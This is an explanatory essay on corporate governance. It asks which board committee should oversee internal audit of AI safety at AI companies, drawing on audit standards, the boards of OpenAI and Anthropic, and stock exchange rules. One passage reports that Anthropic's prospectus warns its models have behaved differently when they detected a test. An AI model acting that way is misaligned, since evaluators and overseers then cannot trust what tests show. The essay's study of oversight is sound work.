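# Should internal audit at AI companies report to the audit committee or the safety committee?

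## Internal audit, board committees and the functional reporting line

Internal audit is the part of a company that tests whether its governance, risk management and controls work. It is independent of the managers it checks. Its head, the chief audit executive (the job title varies), answers to the board, usually through the audit committee. That committee mainly oversees financial reporting, including the accounts and the outside auditor who examines them. Some AI companies also have a safety committee, meaning a board committee that oversees the safety and security of the company's models, whatever its official name. A company with both has to decide which should direct internal audit's work on AI safety and receive the results.

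A hypothetical AI company has published a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Under the framework, staff must test every new model for its usefulness in building biological weapons before anyone in the company uses it for daily work. Internal auditors check the records of five models and find that two were tested three weeks late. The head of research replies that the delay did no harm because earlier versions of both models had passed. The chief audit executive disagrees. Someone on the board has to read the auditors' report, decide who is right, and make the company either follow its rule or openly change it.

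### What internal audit does, and what other teams do

Most of internal audit's vocabulary comes from the *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the rulebook of the profession's international association, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). In the Standards, a finding is a gap between a criterion and the actual condition of the thing under review. Here the criterion is the framework's testing rule, the condition is what the auditors saw in the records, and the gap is three weeks on two models. An auditor can establish this gap without judging whether the rule is good. A useful finding also includes a remedy and the name of the manager who must carry it out.

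The three lines model, which the IIA maintains, is the usual way to distinguish internal audit from the other people who watch over risk at an AI company. People in first-line roles make and deliver the product, and they own the risks that come with it. At an AI company, these are the researchers and engineers who train and ship models. People in second-line roles lend expertise to the first line and monitor and challenge its work. They include compliance officers, security specialists, risk managers and much of the safety team. Internal audit is the third line. Because the lines are roles, one team can hold more than one. A safety team that builds a model's safeguards and then measures how well they hold up is doing both first-line and second-line work.

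The IIA does not object to a head of safety briefing the board directly, but it considers second-line roles "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting line, because the people in them help make management's decisions. Schuett (2023) describes the resulting division of labour in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*. (AGI labs are companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that account. Schuett worries that directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, while a head of research whose career gains from a release has a reason to play down its dangers.

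Outside evaluators typically examine a model or a policy at one moment, with whatever access the company grants, whereas internal auditors work all year. Schuett expects internal auditors to see more, including sensitive research and how people in the company actually behave, and treats internal audit and outside evaluation as complements. But internal auditors are usually employees, so their independence depends heavily on who can set their budget and dismiss them.

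The IIA's model *Internal Audit Charter*, a template for companies to adapt, bars auditors from assessing operations they were responsible for within the previous year. Under this rule, an AI company that moves a safety researcher into internal audit would have to keep that person from auditing their former team's evaluations for at least a year.

### Board committees

A board committee is a smaller group of directors to whom the full board delegates part of its work. The IIA lists audit, risk, finance, planning and compensation as typical subjects. In the three lines model, internal audit answers to the "governing body". The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors (Chartered IIA), the profession's body in the UK and Ireland, defines this term in *Explained* (2020) as the board and its sub-committees. So hardly anyone disputes that internal audit should report to the board, but this principle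 doesn't specify which directors it should report to.

### The powers in the functional line

When internal audit reports to a committee, that committee can have a lot of control over it or almost none. The functional reporting line is the set of powers by which a board or its committee directs internal audit, and the 2024 Standards make it possible to list those powers fairly precisely.

| Power | What the board does under the 2024 Standards |
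|---|---|
| Charter | Approves the document that fixes internal audit's authority, scope and reporting lines |
| Plan | Approves the list of audits for the coming period, and any significant change to it |
| Budget | Approves money and staffing, and discusses at least once a year whether they are enough |
| Appointment | Authorises the hiring and removal of the chief audit executive |
| Pay and appraisal | Gives its views to senior management |
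| Results | Receives conclusions, recurring themes and progress on remedies, and meets the chief audit executive without managers in the room |
| Unresolved risk | Decides what to do when managers have accepted more risk than the company's limits allow |
| Quality | Approves internal audit's performance objectives, and receives an outside assessment of its work at least every five years |

The audit plan comes first. Nobody would have opened the records of those five models if the plan had not included the safety framework. The chief audit executive must base the plan on a company-wide risk assessment, done at least once a year, and explain to the board why any high-risk area is left out. The executive must also tell the board about conflicting demands on the auditors' time, for example if the finance chief wants help with a new accounting system while the safety chief wants the model evaluations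 checked. The directors who hear these explanations are the ones who can reject them.

The budget determines whether internal audit can carry out its plan. The IIA wants the yearly discussion to cover the auditors' capabilities as well as their number, and at an AI company the capabilities are likely to be harder to secure. A chief audit executive who is about to contradict the head of research will also want to know who has the power to remove them and whether those people would use it.

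The 2017 edition of the IIA's standards listed board approval of the chief audit executive's pay as an example of functional reporting, as the IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024) of the old text onto the new one shows. The 2024 edition only has the board give senior management "input" on pay, although the IIA's model charter for that edition has the board approve it. A company can therefore conform to the standards without board approval. For safety work, board approval looks better, because otherwise the people who set the auditor's pay may include those whose releases an audit can delay.

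The outcome of the invented case depends on the power over unresolved risk. The chief audit executive first takes the dispute to the manager responsible for the risk, then to senior management, and if it is still open and the risk still looks too high, to the board. The IIA is explicit that resolving the risk is not the auditor's job. The board decides how to take it up with management. The directors then have to go beyond supervising auditors and judge whether three weeks of internal use without the biological test was tolerable. That judgement requires competence in AI safety, while the other powers in the table mostly require experience in running an audit function.

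The Standards bind directors only loosely, which matters for any redesign. Most of the board's tasks are "essential conditions" rather than requirements, and the "musts" apply to the chief audit executive. If a board declines one of the conditions, the chief audit executive must explain how this could affect the function and discuss alternatives. If they cannot agree, the chief audit executive may conclude that internal audit does not conform with the Standards, which is the only sanction unless a law or stock exchange adds another.

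The other is the meaning of "board", which the glossary defines as the highest-level body charged with governance. Its examples include a board of directors, an audit committee, and any other body with authority over the relevant governance functions. In an organisation with several governing bodies, the word means the "body/bodies" with authority to give internal audit its role and responsibilities. If the structure is unusual, the chief audit executive should document whom the function reports to and how that fits the definition. The audit committee is the only corporate board committee the glossary names, but a safety committee that held the powers in the table would seem to qualify as well, and the plural "bodies" allows for two committees. The definition has no rule for dividing the powers between them. Some are easy to divide, since each committee could approve its own part of the plan,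 but the power to dismiss the chief audit executive cannot be split in this way.

### The administrative line, and the distribution list

A chief audit executive also has an administrative reporting line, usually to an executive who signs expense claims and handles hiring paperwork. The IIA regards the chief executive as the best choice, because an auditor placed that high can more easily challenge other managers. If the line runs to anyone lower, the IIA warns against having internal audit check activities which that person runs. Its example is a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which the same officer runs. The equivalent at an AI company would be a chief audit executive who reports to the head of research and audits evaluations carried out by the research staff.

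The functional and administrative reporting lines overlap somewhat. The Standards list the processes for approving budgets and reviewing the chief audit executive's performance among the administrative matters that a charter should describe. Under the model charter, however, the board approves the budget, reviews the executive's performance and approves the function's expenses. Reading two companies' charters is therefore a better way to compare them than relying on the labels "functional" and "administrative".

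Being on the distribution list is much weaker than either reporting line. A safety committee that gets a copy of every safety audit will learn about the late tests, which is useful. But its members did not choose the subject, cannot fund a follow-up, and have no say if the chief audit executive loses the job over it. They also cannot notice audits that never happened unless someone sends them the audit plan too. People use "report" for all of these relations, so saying that internal audit "reports to" a committee on safety means little without specifying the committee's powers.

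### What a safety audit could cover

A safety audit is internal audit work that tests whether people follow the safety framework and whether its controls are effective. It can examine the model, the surrounding systems, or the company's governance, and each requires a rather different kind of auditor.

At the model level, auditors check whether the technical safety work on a model does what it should. For example, they check whether the test for biological weapons knowledge would detect such knowledge, and whether the classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) still block dangerous answers when a skilled person tries to get round them. An auditor has to read evaluation data, question the choice of test and perhaps rerun part of it. Schuett suggests replication, in which the auditors calculate a risk themselves where the company used a model to quantify it. This work requires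 machine-learning knowledge, and the results soon become outdated because the next model may behave differently.

System-level audits examine the systems and procedures around the model. Auditors check who can access the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whether monitoring catches misuse, and whether the incident team can contain an attack under real conditions. Methods from ordinary IT and cybersecurity auditing carry over well, so an experienced technology auditor could do most of this work. Such an audit can show that the company would notice a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

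Governance-level audits examine decisions, including who approved the release, what information they had and whether they followed the framework. They also check whether the company's public statements match what it did. The auditors interview people, read minutes and walk through procedures, which takes ordinary knowledge of controls. The invented case is an example, since the auditors only had to compare two dates for each model. This is the cheapest kind of safety audit, and its results stay valid longest because committees and approval rules change more slowly than models do. It is also the easiest to pass without being safe. Equifax, the American credit bureau, had risk registers and incident policies on paper before its 2017 data breach, but had still left a known vulnerability unpatched. Similarly, the three models whose tests ran on time would pass a governance audit even if the tests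 were useless.

The directors who receive internal audit's findings need some of the same knowledge as the auditors. A committee of accountants could deal with a finding that tests were run late, but it would have more trouble with a finding that a test misses half of what it is meant to catch, particularly if the head of research contested it. Outside specialists can help with the auditing, and the IIA lets internal audit rely on other people's work, but the chief audit executive has to document the reasons for relying on it and remains responsible for the conclusions. Hiring specialists to help the auditors also doesn't help directors who cannot follow the argument.

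### Schuett's proposal and the options

The most direct proposal for internal audit at these companies is still Schuett's, which the journal *Risk Analysis* published in 2024 under a changed title. Schuett's deliberately modest plan calls for a charter, a chief audit executive, and two full-time auditors at first, rising to three to five within about two years. The team would assess all of the company's risk management practices, starting with the most severe risks, and each project would take perhaps two to four weeks. Because hardly anyone knows both AI and auditing, Schuett would train some experienced auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. In a survey of 51 experts that Schuett cites, 86% agreed that AGI labs should have an internal audit team. Schuett concedes that the evidence for the benefits comes from other industries and may not apply to AI companies.

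Schuett says that internal audit typically reports to the board's audit committee, and recommends that the chief audit executive report to the board, "ideally" to that committee. Schuett's reasons all concern independence from senior management. They are good reasons for reporting to the board, but they would support reporting to any committee of directors who are independent of management, so they do not settle the choice between two such committees.

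A company that has both committees, or could create the missing one, has roughly five options. It can leave every power with the audit committee and send the safety committee copies. It can have safety audit report to the safety committee, which probably means a separate team with its own head, since a single chief audit executive would otherwise work for both committees. Under split reporting, the two committees divide the powers over one internal audit function, and a lead committee hires, pays and removes the chief audit executive and settles conflicts over the plan. The company can also merge the two committees, so that the same directors oversee the accounts and the models. Or internal audit can report to the full board. The IIA already expects the auditor to go to the entire board in one situation, when an ethical concern involves the board's chair.

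## Audit teams and board committees at AI companies today

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a safety committee, and each is building an internal audit team. Neither company mentions its safety committee in its job advertisements for senior auditors, described below. Their boards are structured very differently, so an option that would be simple at Anthropic could require major legal changes at OpenAI.

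### OpenAI's safety committee and its two boards

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the business. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all its directors. The power to remove them comes from a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation.

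Under the same memorandum, the committee can order changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds. Fortune (2026) describes this as a veto. But the committee does not make ordinary release decisions. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated substitute then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

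The committee's veto most resembles one power in the functional reporting line, the power over unresolved risk. If Altman accepted a risk that the committee thought too high, the committee could overrule him. But the committee's powers cover models and procedures, and do not include approving an audit plan or protecting a chief audit executive from dismissal. In the hypothetical case of the late biological tests, the committee could make the research staff change how they schedule testing, but only if someone told it the tests were late.

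OpenAI's history gives an auditor some reason to wonder whether directors would use such a power. The board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety, so the episode didn't test how OpenAI handles a safety finding. Still, it shows that directors with full legal authority over a chief executive can lose a fight with him within a week. The memorandum has since made the safety committee's authority more explicit, but that doesn't guarantee the committee would win a similar fight.

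The safety committee's chair, the machine-learning researcher Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the commercial company's. Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on AI alignment, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends commercial board meetings as a non-voting observer. His Foundation seat does not by itself put him on the safety committee. Many of the Foundation's other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". If she is right, Kolter's absence from the commercial board is a strength.

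This also complicates internal audit. An audit committee for the commercial company would normally consist of that company's own directors, so it and the safety committee would belong to the boards of different legal entities. Kolter would not see an audit report in the company's board papers. A director who sits on both boards might mention it, and Christiano might hear about it as an observer, but this would depend on who happens to hold those roles rather than on a reporting line.

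This makes two of the five options harder. OpenAI would have to move one committee to the other board before merging them. Split reporting would give a non-profit's committee some control over the budget or appointment of internal auditors who presumably work for the company. The IIA's broad definition of "board" doesn't forbid this, and at OpenAI it could well cover the Foundation's board, which chooses the company's directors. But the two boards would have to agree on which powers each holds.

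### What reaches the committee under OpenAI's governance framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It is separate from the Preparedness Framework but partly overlaps with it. Under the new framework, OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. That board also oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. A chief audit executive who wanted to follow all safety oversight at OpenAI would have to deal with three boards.

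The document does not mention internal audit or the audit committee. The people who may propose updates include the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. OpenAI's legal staff run the update process. OpenAI relies on "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" to check that people follow the framework, which is second-line work in the three lines model. The lawyers who oversee changes to the rules may also help check compliance with them. An internal auditor could usefully test whether those reviews take place and whether they detect violations.

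The safety committee therefore hears when OpenAI wants to make an important change to its framework, but the framework includes no similar commitment to tell the committee when staff fail to follow it. OpenAI commits to draft and carry out a remedial plan if it finds that it has not adhered to the European code, but it names no board committee to receive the finding or the plan. OpenAI may well have another procedure for this, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. Still, a committee that approves or questions the rules without regular reports on compliance is in much the same position as one that gets copies of audit reports without the audit plan, because it can only react to what it receives.

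Auditors would find plenty in the framework to test. OpenAI commits itself to:

- writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would stop holding
- deciding every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models
- assessing the whole framework at least once every 12 months
- publishing material updates, with reasons, within 30 days
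- regularly reviewing who can get access to the parameters of unreleased models.

Most of these are governance-level checks that compare a document or a date with a rule, and the last is ordinary IT auditing. Other commitments are much harder to audit. OpenAI uses "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. It treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better techniques may draw out more. An auditor without machine-learning knowledge could confirm that somebody recorded the judgement, but assessing whether it was a good one, or whether the safety margin was wide enough, requires someone with that knowledge.

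The framework also shows how much an audit's result depends on the document that auditors choose as their criterion. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal use only in some cases, and only for risks that come from getting round oversight mechanisms. If the invented case had happened at OpenAI, a biological test that was late for internal use but completed before public release might not have breached this framework, and an audit confined to the framework could have given the research staff a clean result. The same delay could have breached a stricter internal rule. Whoever approves the audit's scope decides which document the auditors check against.

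### OpenAI's new audit team

The best public evidence on OpenAI's internal auditors is a 2026 job advertisement, *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*. It describes a team that is building internal audit "from the ground up" and lists the job under Finance. This shows at most where the team sits administratively, and the team could still report functionally to a board committee. OpenAI says the person hired will support reporting to executive management, regulators and "the Board", but it does not name a committee or specify which of its boards it means.

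The advertised scope extends beyond finance to model governance, the origin and quality of data, responsible AI, monitoring, human oversight, cybersecurity and software development. An auditor with this brief could examine access rights, system logs and code repositories, and could certainly have found the late tests. Applicants need 12 to 15 years or more of experience in fields such as technology audit, security engineering and data risk. OpenAI also wants knowledge of AI and machine-learning risks, although it would accept an ability to learn quickly in place of some of that knowledge. These are good qualifications for system-level and governance-level safety audits, but the team would probably need specialists to judge whether a test for biological weapons knowledge measures the right thing.

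OpenAI's advertisement says the auditor should separate "material risks from lower-value compliance issues". This is sensible advice for any audit function, but how the issues are sorted may depend on which directors oversee the team. Directors who mostly deal with the accounts might treat a three-week delay in testing two models as a lower-value compliance issue, especially if the head of research has told them that no harm resulted. Directors who deal with model safety might be more concerned that the company used untested models for three weeks. An auditor who expects to report to the first group might also leave the delay out of the report.

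OpenAI also wants the team to be an independent checker and a "trusted advisor", and to "drive strong governance and oversight" of AI risks. Advising is a normal part of internal audit. Driving oversight is closer to second-line work, and an auditor who helps design a control for model releases should not later test it. A new team in a company with few settled procedures will get many requests to help design them, and the committee that approves the team's plan would need to limit how many the team accepts.

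### Anthropic's board and its safety committee

Anthropic has a single board, which makes most of the options easier to carry out. It filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its directors. The trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

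Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the filing, names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic describes Liddell as a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper. In announcing Narasimhan's appointment, it said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. Liddell's finance background means he knows what an audit function does and how managers try to manage it, and Narasimhan has spent years with products that must be tested before they can be sold. This committee could therefore probably supervise auditors better than one made up of AI researchers, but it would be less able to judge a technical dispute with the head of research and would have to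 rely on advisers.

Anthropic's board is small enough that the two committees may have to share members. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists the board as of October 7. Of the seven seats, one was empty, two belonged to executives, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and four belonged to Yasmin Razavi, Reed Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. With that board, an audit committee of three non-executive directors would have to include Liddell or Narasimhan. A shared member could easily pass findings between the committees, but that person's reading of a finding could also carry a lot of weight in both.

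The same list weakens the case for having internal audit report to the full board at Anthropic, because two of the six sitting directors ran the company. According to loops, the chief executive broke ties under the certificate of incorporation in force before the share sale, unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. If the directors had split evenly over whether to accept a risk, he could have cast the deciding vote on a risk his own staff had taken. Anthropic expected to change its certificate for the listing, so the rule may have been removed, but the two executives' seats on the board did not depend on it.

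Anthropic has a controlling shareholder, so it may also skip some of the stock exchange's governance rules. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominating and corporate governance committee. Such committees often recommend who should sit on the board's other committees, so an executive could have some say in choosing the directors who oversee safety, even though no executive sits on the safety and risk committee.

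### Who decides on risk at Anthropic

The committee's role in releases seems to be lighter than that of its counterpart at OpenAI. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the committee "helps oversee" model safety and security, while the company decides case by case whether to delay, restrict or withhold a model. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. As an exception, both the board and the Trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' AI systems already pose much of the risk.

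Sharma asks who makes sure that Anthropic obtains the required approvals before it proceeds. This is ordinary internal audit work. An auditor would collect a year's risk reports, pick out those that rely "heavily" on the comparison with other companies, and check that each has two approvals dated before the release. Deciding which reports qualify is awkward, because managers who classify a report differently avoid the extra approval. An auditor who disputes the classification is challenging the chief executive's judgement, and needs a committee that will hear the dispute without the chief executive present.

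It is less clear what that committee could then do. Stokel-Walker consulted Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, about the prospectus. Frazier had not seen an explicit requirement that management defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. A board can generally overrule its executives without such a requirement, but a committee that only "helps oversee" safety might have to take a disputed finding to the full board, where the executives vote too.

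Anthropic has in the past described its board, supported by the Trust and outside partners, as the third line in its safety arrangements. In the IIA's model, the third line is internal audit. Directors who meet a few times a year can sign off on major decisions, but they cannot open the testing records of five models and compare the dates. If the board is the third line, nobody independent of management checks those records for it.

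### Anthropic's audit team

Before the share sale, Anthropic advertised for a *Head of IT SOX* who would report to a Head of Internal Audit. "SOX" is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law that requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. The person hired would look after the IT side of this, including who can change the accounting systems, how new software goes into use, and whether automated checks work. They would report on progress to the company's leadership, the board and the audit committee.

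The advertisement shows that Anthropic most urgently needed help with financial controls as it prepared to go public. These controls have legal deadlines and are checked by an outside auditor, so a small audit team will tend to work on them first. The advertisement presents AI mainly as a tool for testing controls faster, not as something to audit. But it covers only one post in one team, so it cannot show that Anthropic's internal auditors do nothing on safety.

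The post also combines building and checking, since its holder would "design, implement, and monitor" IT controls and test them. Companies preparing for a listing often work this way because nobody else knows how to build the controls, but the practice is hard to reconcile with the one-year bar in the IIA's model charter. If Anthropic asked the same team to start on safety audits, its audit committee or safety committee would have to keep the two roles separate there, so that the people who set up a release checklist did not also certify it.

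Financial and safety audit partly overlap at an AI company. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor: Anthropic's IPO puts AI accountability to the test*, argues that Anthropic has furthest to go in monitoring and reporting failures, and highlights several warnings from its prospectus: its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, its monitoring does not cover all of its deployments, and it may lose sight of its own processes because its model Claude writes most of its code. The first is a matter for specialists in model evaluation. But weak review of Claude's code could let an error into the accounting systems as easily as into the software that guards a model. Such a finding would belong on both committees' agendas, and a single chief audit executive would be better placed to notice it than two separate teams.

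Gadinis also gives a reason to send such findings to directors by a route that managers do not control. In corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the trouble well before outsiders did. This suggests that the information usually exists somewhere in the company and the difficulty is getting it out. These were mostly financial failures, however, so they offer little evidence about which committee should receive a safety finding.

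| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Audit team | New team, listed under Finance | Head of Internal Audit, with a team for financial controls |
| AI subjects in the advertised work | Model governance, monitoring, human oversight | Not part of the advertised financial-controls post |
| Named recipients of reports | Executives, regulators and "the Board" | Leadership, the board and the audit committee, for financial IT controls |
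| Safety committee | Safety and Security Committee, on the Foundation's board | Safety and risk committee, on the company's board |
| Named members | Zico Kolter (chair) | Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell |
| Committee's role in releases | Can halt them | Helps oversee model safety and security |
| Who normally decides on risk | Chief executive or a designated substitute | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
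| Link from internal audit to the safety committee | None in the advertisement or the governance framework | None in the advertisement |

### Companies with other large businesses

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had audit committees long before they built large AI models, and their internal auditors also cover advertising, cloud services or consumer products. SpaceX joined this group when it absorbed xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, before filing a prospectus in June 2026. The audit plan at such a company has to divide time between businesses as well as between finance and safety. If one committee approves the whole plan at SpaceX, for example, it can weigh auditing a model evaluation against auditing a launch system, but it may leave out the model evaluation every year.

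Such companies also differ in what they count as a problem. Gadinis contrasts Anthropic's prospectus, which describes holding back a model until safeguards were ready, with SpaceX's, which presented Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as giving users more flexibility and control. Internal auditors can report a product feature as a finding only if it breaks a rule. If the company has not written such a rule, changing whom the auditors report to will not create one, although a safety committee may be more likely than an audit committee to ask why it is missing.

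## What listing rules, audit standards and AI law allow

An AI company's freedom to choose which committee oversees internal audit depends mostly on where its shares trade. A private company can assign oversight to any of its directors, and a company listed on Nasdaq has almost as much freedom. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires the audit committee to oversee internal audit and does not let the board delegate that task to a safety committee. European and Californian AI rules require companies to govern severe risks but let them choose the committee. The IIA's Standards would accept either committee.

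### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, makes the audit committee of a listed company directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. The committee must also set up procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing, including a confidential and anonymous channel for employees. It can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. The company must disclose whether the committee includes a financial expert and, if it doesn't, explain why. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, put most of these duties into its Rule 10A-3, which the exchanges must apply to the companies they list.

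The Act does not give the audit committee similar powers over the chief audit executive. Congress mentioned internal audit mainly to stop a company's outside auditor from also supplying it. The SEC narrowed that ban to work on accounting controls, financial systems and financial statements, so an accounting firm could in principle audit both a company's books and its model evaluations. But the audit committee would have to approve the extra work in advance, even if the safety committee wanted it.

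The Act affects internal auditors' work through financial controls. The chief executive and chief financial officer must tell the outside auditor and the audit committee about any significant deficiency in these controls. If Anthropic's auditors found that poorly reviewed code had weakened its accounting systems, the audit committee might have a legal right to hear about it. The Act has no similar requirement to report that staff ran a biological test three weeks late.

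Securities law can still apply to safety findings. A listed company needs procedures for getting important information from its staff to the people who write its public filings. If an internal audit found much larger gaps in Anthropic's monitoring than investors would gather from its filings, the directors who oversee those filings would need to know, even if the safety committee had ordered the audit.

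### The New York Stock Exchange

The NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* requires every company with listed common shares, apart from some funds and foreign companies, to have an internal audit function. Its job is to give managers and the audit committee "ongoing assessments" of risk management and internal control. The company may outsource the function, but not to its outside auditor.

The audit committee helps the board oversee how well internal audit performs. It must meet the internal auditors separately from managers and report regularly to the board, including on any problems with internal audit. The exchange also expects the committee to discuss internal audit's responsibilities, budget and staffing with the outside auditor. A comment at the end of the rule makes these functions the "sole responsibility" of the audit committee and forbids the board to allocate them to another committee.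 This restriction seems deliberate, because the exchange lets boards reassign the work of the nominating and compensation committees to other committees of independent directors.

However, the exchange does not specify who holds most of the powers in the functional reporting line, which include approving internal audit's charter and plan and hiring, paying and removing the chief audit executive. A board would plainly break the rule if it moved the whole line to its safety committee. It could probably let the safety committee approve the safety part of the plan, or interview candidates for chief audit executive, as long as the audit committee still oversaw the function's performance. Giving the safety committee the sole power of dismissal would be harder to defend, because directors who cannot remove the head of a function have little control over how it performs.

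An NYSE company could also create a safety audit team outside its internal audit function, whose head reports to the safety committee. The exchange requires an internal audit function but does not prohibit other teams from doing internal checks. It accepts that many companies, particularly financial ones, manage risk through bodies other than the audit committee, and the audit committee then has to review those arrangements only "in a general manner". But internal audit would still have to assess the company's risk management, so the audit committee could have internal audit check the separate team's work. If the separate team did essentially the same job as internal audit, the exchange might object that the board had given the audit committee's work to another committee.

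A company newly listed on the NYSE currently has one year to set up internal audit. In August 2026 the SEC published an NYSE proposal to allow five years. *IPOs* (Dunshee, 2026) summarises the exchange's reasons: new companies are busy upgrading their accounting systems and hiring staff, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protects investors, and Nasdaq doesn't require internal audit at all. Internal auditors objected strongly. CFO Brew's *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline* counted more than 100 comment letters, and the IIA asked the SEC to reject the change (Cohn, 2026, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*).

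The argument from Sarbanes-Oxley is reasonable for accounting controls, which managers must assess and certify anyway. It is much weaker for safety controls, because the Act does not require anyone to test them. With a five-year grace period, an AI company could list on the NYSE and release several generations of models before it needed an internal auditor.

The transition period also gives the audit committee a head start over the safety committee. Until the internal audit function exists, the audit committee helps the board oversee its design and meets the staff who are building it. Directors chosen for their knowledge of finance would therefore help decide what kind of auditors the company hires and what those auditors examine, perhaps before anyone had raised safety audits.

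### Nasdaq

Nasdaq came close to adopting the same rule. In February 2013 it proposed requiring every listed company to have an internal audit function, and companies already listed would have had until the end of that year to comply. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2013), Nasdaq intended that only the audit committee would oversee the function and that it could not delegate this to another board committee.

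The proposal drew 42 comment letters, many of them from chief financial officers of fairly small companies. Nasdaq withdrew it on May 7, 2013, saying that it wanted to consider the comments and would file a revised version (SEC, *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Change*, 2013). Nasdaq still does not require listed companies to have internal audit, though many of the larger ones do, according to Cooley's *NYSE Proposes Extending Internal Audit Transition Period*.

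Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and now Anthropic are all listed on Nasdaq, so the only American listing rule that clearly prevents a board from moving internal audit to its safety committee does not apply to them. A Nasdaq company could give the safety committee every power in the functional reporting line and still comply with the exchange's rules. It would need an audit committee for the duties in Rule 10A-3, but those concern the outside auditor and accounting complaints.

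Exchanges can also write rules about AI safety. In December 2026 the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, asked the SEC to approve standards under which companies would have their AI risk policies and safeguards independently examined each year and would report on them publicly, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). A company that adopted such standards would have to decide whether the audit committee or the safety committee should deal with the examiner's conclusions.

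### Controlled companies and independent directors

Anthropic's status as a controlled company makes little difference to its audit committee. A controlled company is one in which a single person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for electing directors. Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* explains that Nasdaq does not require such a company to have a majority of independent directors or an independent compensation committee. The company still needs an independent audit committee, according to FindLaw's *SEC Approves NYSE and NASDAQ Proposals Relating to Director Independence*. The NYSE has the same exemptions and audit committee requirement, and also requires controlled companies to have internal audit.

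Securities Law Blog's *Drill Down On NASDAQ Audit Committee Requirements* (2019) lists Rule 10A-3's own exemptions, including those for certain subsidiaries, foreign companies and asset-backed securities, but not for controlled companies as such. Anthropic could therefore put its president on its nominating committee but not keep her on its audit committee.

A newly listed company needs one independent audit committee member when it lists, a majority within 90 days after its registration takes effect, and a fully independent committee within a year. For Anthropic, the last deadline is roughly November 2027. Until then, the committee that supervises its new internal auditors could include someone who is not independent of management.

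The exchanges have no equivalent independence rule for safety committees. A board could legally fill one with executives, including the head of research whose staff ran the late tests, though that would be a poor choice for overseeing auditors. A company that gives its safety committee any power over internal audit therefore has to write its own independence rule.

The audit committee's stricter test can also keep out useful people. Its members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company, so an AI researcher whom the company pays for technical advice could sit on the safety committee but not the audit committee. On the NYSE, every audit committee member must also be financially literate or become so within a reasonable time. If a listed company merged the two committees, every member of the merged committee would have to pass the audit committee's test.

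### Corporate governance codes

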